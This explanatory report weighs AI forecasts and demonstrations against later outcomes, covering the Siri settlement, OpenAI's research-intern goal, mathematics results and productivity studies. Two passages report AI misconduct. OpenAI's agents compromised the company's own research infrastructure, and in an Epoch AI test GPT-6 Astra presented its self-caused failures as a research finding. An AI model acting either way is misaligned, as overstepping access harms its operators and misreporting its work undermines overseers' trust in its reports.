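Buyers began suing Apple in March 2025, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement that covers about 37 million iPhones. A survey commissioned by the buyers' lawyers estimated that people paid 5.5% more because of the promised Siri, or about $2.26 billion in total, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). The settlement is about 11% of that total.

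A judge gave the $250 million settlement preliminary approval in July (MacDailyNews' *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved* (2026)). Owners have until 21 December to claim up to $95 per device, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). If the owners of all 37 million phones claimed, the fund would pay less than $7 per phone. A shareholder, Eric Tucker, also sued in June 2025, alleging that Apple had made false statements about Siri that hurt its share price (MacTech (2026)).

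Apple had argued that buyers lose nothing once a software update delivers the advertised feature, citing an earlier case against Hewlett-Packard, but the settlement meant that no court ruled on this for Siri. The argument seems weak for a phone, because someone who bought an iPhone 16 at launch waited two years for the feature, a large part of the phone's useful life.

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, had already objected to an "Available Now" banner above features that Apple had not yet released. It found that footnotes did not correct the impression that the features were available. Google made its Gemini video harder to find after the watchdog asked about it. Companies comply with the watchdog's decisions voluntarily, but the buyers' lawyers quoted its findings against Apple in court.

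Government agencies have mostly pursued smaller companies. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting their use of AI. The two paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has brought or resolved more than a dozen AI cases since late 2024. Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as over 98% accurate, but tests found it was 53% accurate. Air AI had claimed its product could replace customer-service staff. Its March 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment and banned its operators from marketing business opportunities.

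In 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because both systems needed an attentive driver. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive, but gave Tesla time to correct it to avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, and in February 2026 the DMV decided not to suspend the licence.

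These cases mostly involve companies' claims about what their products could already do, not forecasts. US securities law protects many forward-looking statements if they come with adequate warnings, so an executive who predicts self-driving "next year" usually takes less legal risk than a company that advertises it as finished, even if both mislead the same customers.

### Were the demonstrations right about the direction?

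Defenders of such demonstrations argue that they are often early, not wrong. The later history of these seven cases mostly supports this.

| Case | Kind of problem | When it came out | When the ability became real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla video, October 2016 | Unfinished product, hidden human help | January 2023 | June 2025 for one delivery; 2026 for taxis in limited areas |
| Duplex, May 2018 | Hidden human operators | Partly disclosed at once; figures in May 2019 | November 2018, with human help |
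| Gemini video, December 2023 | Edited timing and hidden prompts | Within days | December 2024 |
| Devin, March 2024 | Chosen examples, misdescribed job | April 2024 | Gradually, during 2025 and 2026 |
| Siri, June 2024 | Unfinished product | March 2025 | September 2026 |
| Optimus, October 2024 | Hidden human operators | Within days | No clear date |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Misdescribed results | Within days | Early 2026, for other problems |

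Six of the seven abilities now exist in some form, but the wait ranged from a few months to almost nine years, and viewers couldn't have predicted its length from the videos. Tesla's video looked at least as convincing as Google's, yet Tesla owners still can't let their cars drive without supervision.

Predicting the direction is also fairly easy. Several large companies were already working on self-driving in 2016, and anyone could have guessed that phone assistants would improve. The list is also biased towards the defenders' view, because most of these companies were rich enough to keep working on the product for years. A start-up that closes soon after a misleading demonstration is less likely to be remembered.

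An honest demonstration can be a worse guide to a technology's direction than a staged one. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* without hidden operators, but its later use in cancer care was disappointing.

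## Which predictions were met on time or early?

OpenAI met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, at least by its own definition. Altman correctly predicted that 2026 would bring AI with novel insights, and the results were much bigger than he had suggested. AI also outscored every human team at a leading programming contest in the year he had predicted. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which most forecasters had thought unlikely.

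### The automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream (OpenAI, 2025), Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. He added that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Neither he nor Pachocki, the chief scientist, precisely defined what "intern-level" meant at first, and the company's description of the assistant changed over the following year.

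| When | How OpenAI described the intern | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Quite capable", and able to speed up researchers meaningfully using a lot of computing power | OpenAI's livestream |
| March 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | Works "mostly autonomously", but for less time than a full researcher and on more specific tasks | Unsupervised Learning |
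| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI's announcement |

OpenAI therefore defined the goal after setting it, but part of the definition came before the deadline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes Pachocki giving the "few days" standard about six months earlier. The requirement that tasks be well defined also dates from the spring. In Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he expected the intern to test a particular idea for improving a model, but not to respond to a request such as "solve alignment".

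The phrase "under human direction" is harder to reconcile with "mostly autonomously". It could mean only that a person chooses the task, or that a person keeps correcting the agent. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported a stricter test, under which the intern should handle whole pieces of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments. If OpenAI did set that test, its September announcement doesn't include a result for it.

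### The evidence for the intern

The best-known figure in the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, as *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explains, so a researcher who leaves four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays even if none of them produces anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead described the figure as more than three days of research output. The figure does show that researchers had come to rely on agents, whose total running time was still below human working time before June.

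Changes in how researchers get help are better evidence that the agents are useful. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and one team stopped its help sessions because agents were solving the problems people used to bring. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

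The most relevant evidence is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge this and excluded uncertain outcomes. This may overstate the agents' success rate, because open-ended tasks are more likely to end without a clear result. Even so, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These are the longest tasks whose results the announcement describes in words, and they would take a person at most one working day rather than a few.

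OpenAI published more detail in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This is a big improvement in seven months, but agents still needed help with about two-thirds of the longer tasks, and an intern with that record would need a lot of supervision.

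Longer tasks would presumably be harder. If a three-day task consisted of three day-long tasks, and an agent had an independent 35% chance of completing each, it would complete all three without help only about 4% of the time. The chances aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher. But these numbers make it unlikely that OpenAI could usually leave an agent alone for several days.

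### What the definition leaves out

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that finishes one in ten three-day tasks meets it, as does one that finishes nine in ten. Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, concludes that agents struggle with core software engineering.

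The definition also excludes deciding what to research. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. That is reasonable for an intern, but it made the goal much less ambitious than automating research as a whole.

The definition also does not require the agents to behave well, although a company would probably dismiss a human intern who compromised its systems, even if their experiments were good. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training.

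Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI did publish the unflattering figure about interventions. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support. Its title confirms the general direction, but the paper adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher and so a less independent source, told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

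OpenAI met the goal by the definition it gave in September. No one has shown that the intern meets a stricter definition, which would require it to usually finish a few days' work with little help.

### Novel insights in 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman predicted that 2026 would "likely" bring novel insights, but he did not define them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the prediction bold in *Thanks For the Memos*, but noted that whether it was bold depended on what terms like "novel insights" meant.

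On the weakest reading, the forecast had already come true when Altman wrote it. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. A fair criterion should therefore require more than a small improvement like this. It could require AI to settle a question that specialists had tried hard to answer, with no person supplying the main idea.

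AI met that standard comfortably. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a certain logic problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input. The next month, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.

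*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. At OpenAI's September conference, a research lead said the company's models had helped solve more than 100 problems that had been open for decades, according to *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026).

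According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI was not mainly searching through huge numbers of cases for counterexamples, which would require less insight than a proof. How often a problem is mentioned is a better measure of its fame than of its importance, but famous problems are a demanding test because many people have already tried to solve them.

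Altman's forecast clearly came true. If "likely" means 60% to 90%, its Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.16. His later version was too cautious. In the October 2025 livestream, he thought it plausible that models would begin to make "small discoveries" in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. Models made the larger ones in mathematics and computer science in 2026.

### Competitive programming

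In February 2025 Altman told an audience in Tokyo that OpenAI's models were quickly climbing the rankings of competitive programmers, who race to solve short, difficult coding problems. The company's first reasoning model had ranked around millionth in the world, its o3 model was 175th, and an internal model was about 50th. He thought an OpenAI model might rank first by the end of the year.

The best test came that September at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in Baku, where university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system competed in a separate AI track with the same problems and time limit, and solved all 12. The best human team solved 11, and a Google system solved 10.

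On this evidence, the prediction came true more than three months early. Taken literally, it is slightly less clear, because Altman was talking about a ranking of individuals over many contests and the finals are a single team contest. Other results that summer were a little weaker. In July, an OpenAI system came second to a Polish programmer in a ten-hour contest in Tokyo, and in August another would have placed sixth among the human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. A strict grader could call the prediction unresolved, but AI had at least reached the level of the best humans by the date he gave.

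This forecast about contests came true in a year when AI agents still struggled with much ordinary software work. Contest problems are short and completely specified, and a computer tests each answer immediately.

### The mathematics olympiad

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' time limit, scoring the 35 points needed for gold. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

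A year earlier, Google DeepMind had come within one point of gold, although its systems needed up to three days for some problems. By then a gold medal in 2025 was a fairly safe prediction, but it had not been in 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano made the forecasts behind their bet. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold level by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%.

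AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a hit for Yudkowsky, but he gave it only a 16% chance, so he was not predicting that it would happen. The result does favour him over Christiano, who gave it half that probability. Yudkowsky's Brier score is about 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then, and this forecast held up better. In 2025 the hardest was the sixth problem, which neither company's system solved.

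Others expected much slower progress. Experienced forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI only about a 2% chance of gold by 2025. Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's olympiad work, has said that in 2021 he predicted AI would score just 30% by July 2025 on a much easier mathematics benchmark.

### What the hits have in common

| Prediction | Test fixed in advance? | Who judged the result | Forecaster's control over it |
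|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Partly | OpenAI | High |
| Novel insights | No | Mathematicians and proof-checking software | Moderate, since rivals' results also counted |
| First in competitive programming | Mostly | The contest's judges | High over the system, none over the problems |
| Olympiad gold | Yes | Olympiad coordinators and former medallists | None |

A clearly defined task helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a prediction will be met on time. Tesla missed the date for its promised drive from Los Angeles to New York, even though the task was well defined, anyone could have checked whether it happened, and Tesla controlled the work. Facebook's researchers also knew exactly what they wanted their assistant to do, but they underestimated how many requests it would need in order to learn to book a restaurant.

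The more important difference is probably how easily a developer can check each attempt during training. Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when software can mark the answers. Pachocki said on Unsupervised Learning that mathematics had been a guide for OpenAI's research because it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a maths problem than whether it has written good software. A model can attempt millions of problems this way, whereas a self-driving car may drive very far before it meets a situation it handles badly.

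Success is also harder to dispute when results can be checked quickly. Programmers can test a contest solution in seconds, and software can determine whether a formal proof is valid. It takes much longer to learn whether an AI intern's experiment was a good use of a week. The research intern's work is the hardest of the four to check, which may be why that prediction is the least convincing success.

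The forecasters' control over the outcome is a weaker explanation for why these predictions were met. Nobody who made the olympiad forecasts in 2021 controlled the result, and Altman's forecast about insights came true partly because of work by OpenAI's competitors. Control mattered most for the intern, because OpenAI had set that target for itself.

### Does meeting a target show foresight?

A company that meets its own target has shown that it can plan. Success was not guaranteed, since OpenAI has missed other targets, such as the one for how many people would use ChatGPT Agent. But meeting a target is weaker evidence of forecasting skill when the company has more freedom to define success.

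A company's announcement that it met its own prediction is weaker evidence that it understands its progress than success on a strict test set by outsiders. As a rough illustration, suppose a company that understands its progress well could announce success 90% of the time, and one that understands it poorly could do so 60% of the time, by adding resources or choosing a lenient definition. If we initially thought the two equally likely, an announcement of success would raise the chance that the company understood its progress from 50% to only 60%. If outsiders had set a strict test that the first company would still pass 90% of the time but the second only 20%, success would raise that chance to about 82%.

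OpenAI had a reason for its date. In the livestream, Pachocki said that models could already do tasks that took people about five hours, and that this length was growing rapidly. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. At those rates, five hours would become 15 to 34 hours in the 11 months to September 2026. That is roughly two to four working days, in line with the "few days" OpenAI predicted. Trusting the trend was good judgement, but outsiders with the same figures could have made the same forecast.

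Altman was also less certain beforehand than his later account suggests. At the September conference, Constantin reports, he told developers that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months. In the original statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he had called this plausible and warned that OpenAI might be completely wrong. If those warnings would have excused a failure, they also reduce the credit due for the success.

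Gear Live suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before, rather than how much OpenAI spends on agents. This would test whether the intern speeds up research, although faster progress could also come from more computing power. OpenAI could test this more directly by publishing a required success rate, then letting outsiders choose a random sample of its multi-day research tasks and grade the agents' work. It could still do this for the automated researcher it plans to have by March 2028.

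## Do predictions about use miss more often than predictions about test scores?

Industry leaders' predictions about how AI will be used have missed more often than their predictions about test scores. But forecasters in surveys have made large errors on both kinds of question, and one of the largest was about revenue, which grew much faster than they expected.

### Two guesses by Amodei

Dario Amodei made one prediction about test scores and one about use within four months. The test-score prediction, from November 2024, was about SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in software projects. Anthropic's newest model had scored about 50%, and he guessed that "in another year we'll probably be at 90%", but added that he didn't really know (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

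The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% the following April. AI therefore took about 17 months to reach the score he had expected it to reach in 12.

His March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months was further off. Even at Anthropic, AI's share of merged code had only just passed 80% in May 2026, 14 months after he spoke.

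This comparison hints that predictions about use miss more often, but the prediction about code was also much bolder. AI was already halfway to 100% on SWE-bench when Amodei made his guess about that test, whereas it had been writing almost none of Anthropic's code a few weeks before he predicted 90%. An equally bold guess about a test score might have missed just as badly.

### The leaders' other predictions

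The table below sorts the main predictions by industry leaders that are settled or nearly so.

| What the prediction was about | Came true on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, contests and proofs | Altman: first place in competitive programming; Altman: novel insights | Amodei: 90% on SWE-bench |
| Other abilities | OpenAI: research intern, by its own definition; Musk: a car that delivers itself | Hinton: better than radiologists in five years; Musk: coast-to-coast drive; Musk: smarter than any human; Weil: real-world chores (partly met) |
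| Use and its effects | Brin: self-driving rides for the public, if supervised rides count | Amodei: 90% of code; Musk: a million robotaxis; Musk: ride hailing for half of Americans; Ford, General Motors and Lyft: driverless taxis; Altman: agents change companies' output; Benioff: a billion agents |

Predictions about use did worst, but five of the eight that failed were about driverless taxis, so one difficult technology explains much of the result. Predictions about abilities such as driving and reading scans also did badly. A prediction's accuracy may therefore depend more on whether the task can be tested cheaply and in isolation than on whether the prediction is about ability or use.

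### What groups of forecasters got wrong

Surveys avoid some of the bias in a list of famous predictions, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. At the time, the best AI scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%.

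Forecasters did better in a survey by the AI Digest, an educational website about AI. Around the end of 2024, its 421 respondents predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
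| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
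| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. The forecasts for revenue and public concern were less accurate. Revenue was almost double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated number explains about 40% of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year.

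Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, made the same mistake. She reports in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated almost every benchmark in the survey but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. For December 2026 she expects revenue of $110 billion, with a 60% chance of it being between $60 billion and $300 billion.

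OpenAI's staff underestimated demand for ChatGPT. Before its release in 2022, some of them bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, The Atlantic reported in 2023. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Revenue and user numbers measure how many people try AI or pay for it. Most of the leaders' failed predictions depended on AI doing jobs that people had been doing or changing what companies produce. A company can buy subscriptions for all its staff in a week, long before it knows how to reorganise their work. It therefore makes sense to forecast sales of AI separately from its effects.

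### Mathematics ahead, parties on track

Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. They covered five subjects, each with an easier task that she gave about an 80% chance and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She checked them on 13 August.

AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several AI systems had earned a perfect score at July's International Mathematical Olympiad, which met her easier prediction. Her harder prediction was that an AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. She thought AI had met this "in spirit" because it had settled more than a dozen open questions. Others doubted it could explain the results well enough to write the papers by itself.

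Logistics was only roughly on track. AI seemed to have every skill needed to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but Cotra knew of no clear case of an AI organising one from start to finish. Planning a wedding for 100 was still far beyond what AI could do. Video was also roughly on track, and games were a little ahead. In June, for example, Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

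Overall, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She also relied heavily on two AI models to help with the grading.

All ten predictions were about ability, yet mathematics still moved ahead of logistics, probably because software can check a proof but not a party.

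### How small failures add up

One mistake can make a long job fail, even if each step is very reliable. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last two agents would score less than one point apart on a benchmark of single steps. But an employer with a 100-step job would find the first unreliable and the second quite useful. This helps explain why a model can have excellent scores but few users, and why use can then rise quickly after a small improvement.

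The calculation understates the success rate of agents that check their work. If the 99% agent noticed and fixed half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise to 61%. Coding agents can often do this by running the code, but an agent that orders the wrong cake may not find out in time to correct the order.

Work that AI can't do also limits the gain. Suppose AI speeds up tenfold the tasks that take 80% of a job's time and leaves the rest unchanged. The job then takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated tasks took no time, the job would be only five times as fast. An executive who sees the tenfold gain in a demonstration can easily overestimate the gain for the whole job.

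However, people can respond by changing their mix of work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this idea to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers achieve now that each contributor merges eight times as much code. He assumed they had spent half their time on code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and AI didn't speed up that work, neither code nor research output could more than double. Merged code rose eightfold, so this limit can't hold unless much of the code is padding or barely useful.

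Kwa's simplest model calculates productivity by multiplying the square root of the amount of code by the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. His central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times if AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is a rough guess from an earlier METR trial. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

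Progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't increase. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make AI research only 1.8 times as fast. In this model, eight times as much code gives less than twice the progress.

Other causes of delay have little to do with the model's abilities. One is legal liability, as with radiologists' reports. Another is the buying process. According to Chen and Stratton, buying a coding tool typically involves gathering information, getting security and legal approval, and running a small pilot. Someone then has to connect the tool to the company's systems, and staff have to change their habits.

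### Were programmers more productive?

These effects are easiest to measure in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

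The result applies to experts working on projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, so executives' impressions of their staff's productivity are doubtful evidence too.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. The confidence intervals for both estimates included a 9% slowdown, so neither group clearly benefited.

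METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this problem worse.

Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tasks they hold back. If the held-back tasks would make up 30% of their work without AI, the true saving is about 18%, more than four times the trial's estimate. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low because developers hold back tasks like these.

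In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Participants also thought that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR was measuring a slowdown at that time, although in a different group, so the survey's estimates are probably too high.

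Chen and Stratton provide better evidence about whole companies. They compared firms that had adopted AI tools with those that had not yet done so, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%.

Finished work increased much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms completed, and found small increases that could have been due to chance. Their results rule out a gain of more than 12%. They also found no sign that firms were taking on larger tasks, which could have hidden an improvement.

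Code review seems to account for most of the missing gain. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents had no significant effect on employment, and the results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff.

These figures average enthusiastic users with colleagues who hardly used the tools, and they end before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. A gain of at most 12% in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2027, but it is far smaller than the change in companies' output that Altman had thought possible in 2025.

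### High scores and failed tasks

Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found that benchmark scores can be a poor guide even to what a model can do in an office. According to Stewart, each of the six models in the October 2026 round had its own workspace, about the same information as a new employee, and one attempt at each of 11 tasks with no human help.

Hong and colleagues explain that the best models' average score of 65% doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. The requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, and a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

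A second round in November compared six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. One research group's tasks are a small sample, but the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

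Adoption can be quick once a model is good enough. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

### Is adoption slow by nature?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products as separate stages. The last stage can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, however good the models are.

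Narayanan and Kapoor give electricity as an example. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the new source of power and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that counting users exaggerates adoption. By one estimate, 40% of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but workers used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours.

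The main reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could help install itself. A capable agent could write the software that connects it to a company's systems, learn the company's procedures and train the staff. Patel made a similar argument to Amodei in February 2026, asking whether slow adoption was just an excuse for models that weren't good enough. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Amodei thought that adoption would be extremely fast by historical standards but not instant, because large companies still have to go through legal and security checks.

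Many of the failed predictions support Patel's suspicion. Tesla's cars didn't drive across the country in 2017 because the software couldn't do it, and ChatGPT's agent got stuck on a drop-down menu. Slow adoption doesn't explain these failures, because there was no finished product to adopt.

Programming gives a rough idea of how long wider adoption takes when a product works. AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, and developers at companies surveyed by DX estimated that it wrote about half of theirs from April to June 2026. If the two figures are comparable, a typical company was only six to eight months behind Anthropic.

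Radiology has been much slower. Software beat most of the radiologists in a 2019 mammogram comparison, but Vara wasn't certified to report normal screens without a radiologist until 2026. Some of those seven years went into improving and testing the software, but hospitals also had to settle who was responsible for mistakes, which a more capable agent can't do for them.

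## What do forecasters say after a date has passed?

Of the leaders whose predictions failed, Sam Altman has come closest to simply saying he was wrong. Geoffrey Hinton conceded that his timing was wrong but defended the rest of his prediction. Dario Amodei maintained that his prediction had come true, and Tesla changed its wording. Political experts gave similar answers in a much earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

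### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s, Tetlock watched American political advisers misjudge the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he recalled that both groups then explained away what happened. He decided to track the accuracy of experts' forecasts, and over almost 20 years he collected about 28,000 of them from 284 experts.

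Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or getting stronger. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, they typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, yet they did barely better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. Collins adds that knowing a subject well raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

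The experts had given numbers on fixed questions, so they couldn't easily dispute what they had predicted. Many instead disputed what the result meant. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences.

| Defence | What the forecaster claims |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | The forecast depended on something that didn't happen, so the outcome was no test of it |
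| An outside shock | A very unlikely event upset a sound forecast |
| It almost happened | The result was too close to count as a miss |
| Just off on timing | The event is still coming |
| Nobody could have known | The subject is too unpredictable to forecast |
| It was the right mistake to make | An error in the other direction would have been worse |
| Bad luck | The odds were fair, and the less likely outcome happened |

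Any of these defences can be true, but the experts applied them unevenly. Collins notes that they often called their own misses near misses, but almost none of them excused a rival's miss for the same reason.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories. The hedgehogs made worse forecasts and relied more on the defences. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but according to LeCompte this closed the gap only when the credit was implausibly large. In an earlier chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he also found that experts who strongly preferred simple, settled explanations were more likely to be overconfident and to hold on to their beliefs.

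People who use these defences learn less from their mistakes. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall, by Bayes' theorem, to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 36%. After wrong forecasts, Tetlock's foxes lowered their confidence by 59% of the amount the theorem required, and his hedgehogs by only 19%. In this example, the fox would still be 54% sure of the theory and the hedgehog 72%. After correct forecasts, the hedgehogs raised their confidence by 80% of the required amount.

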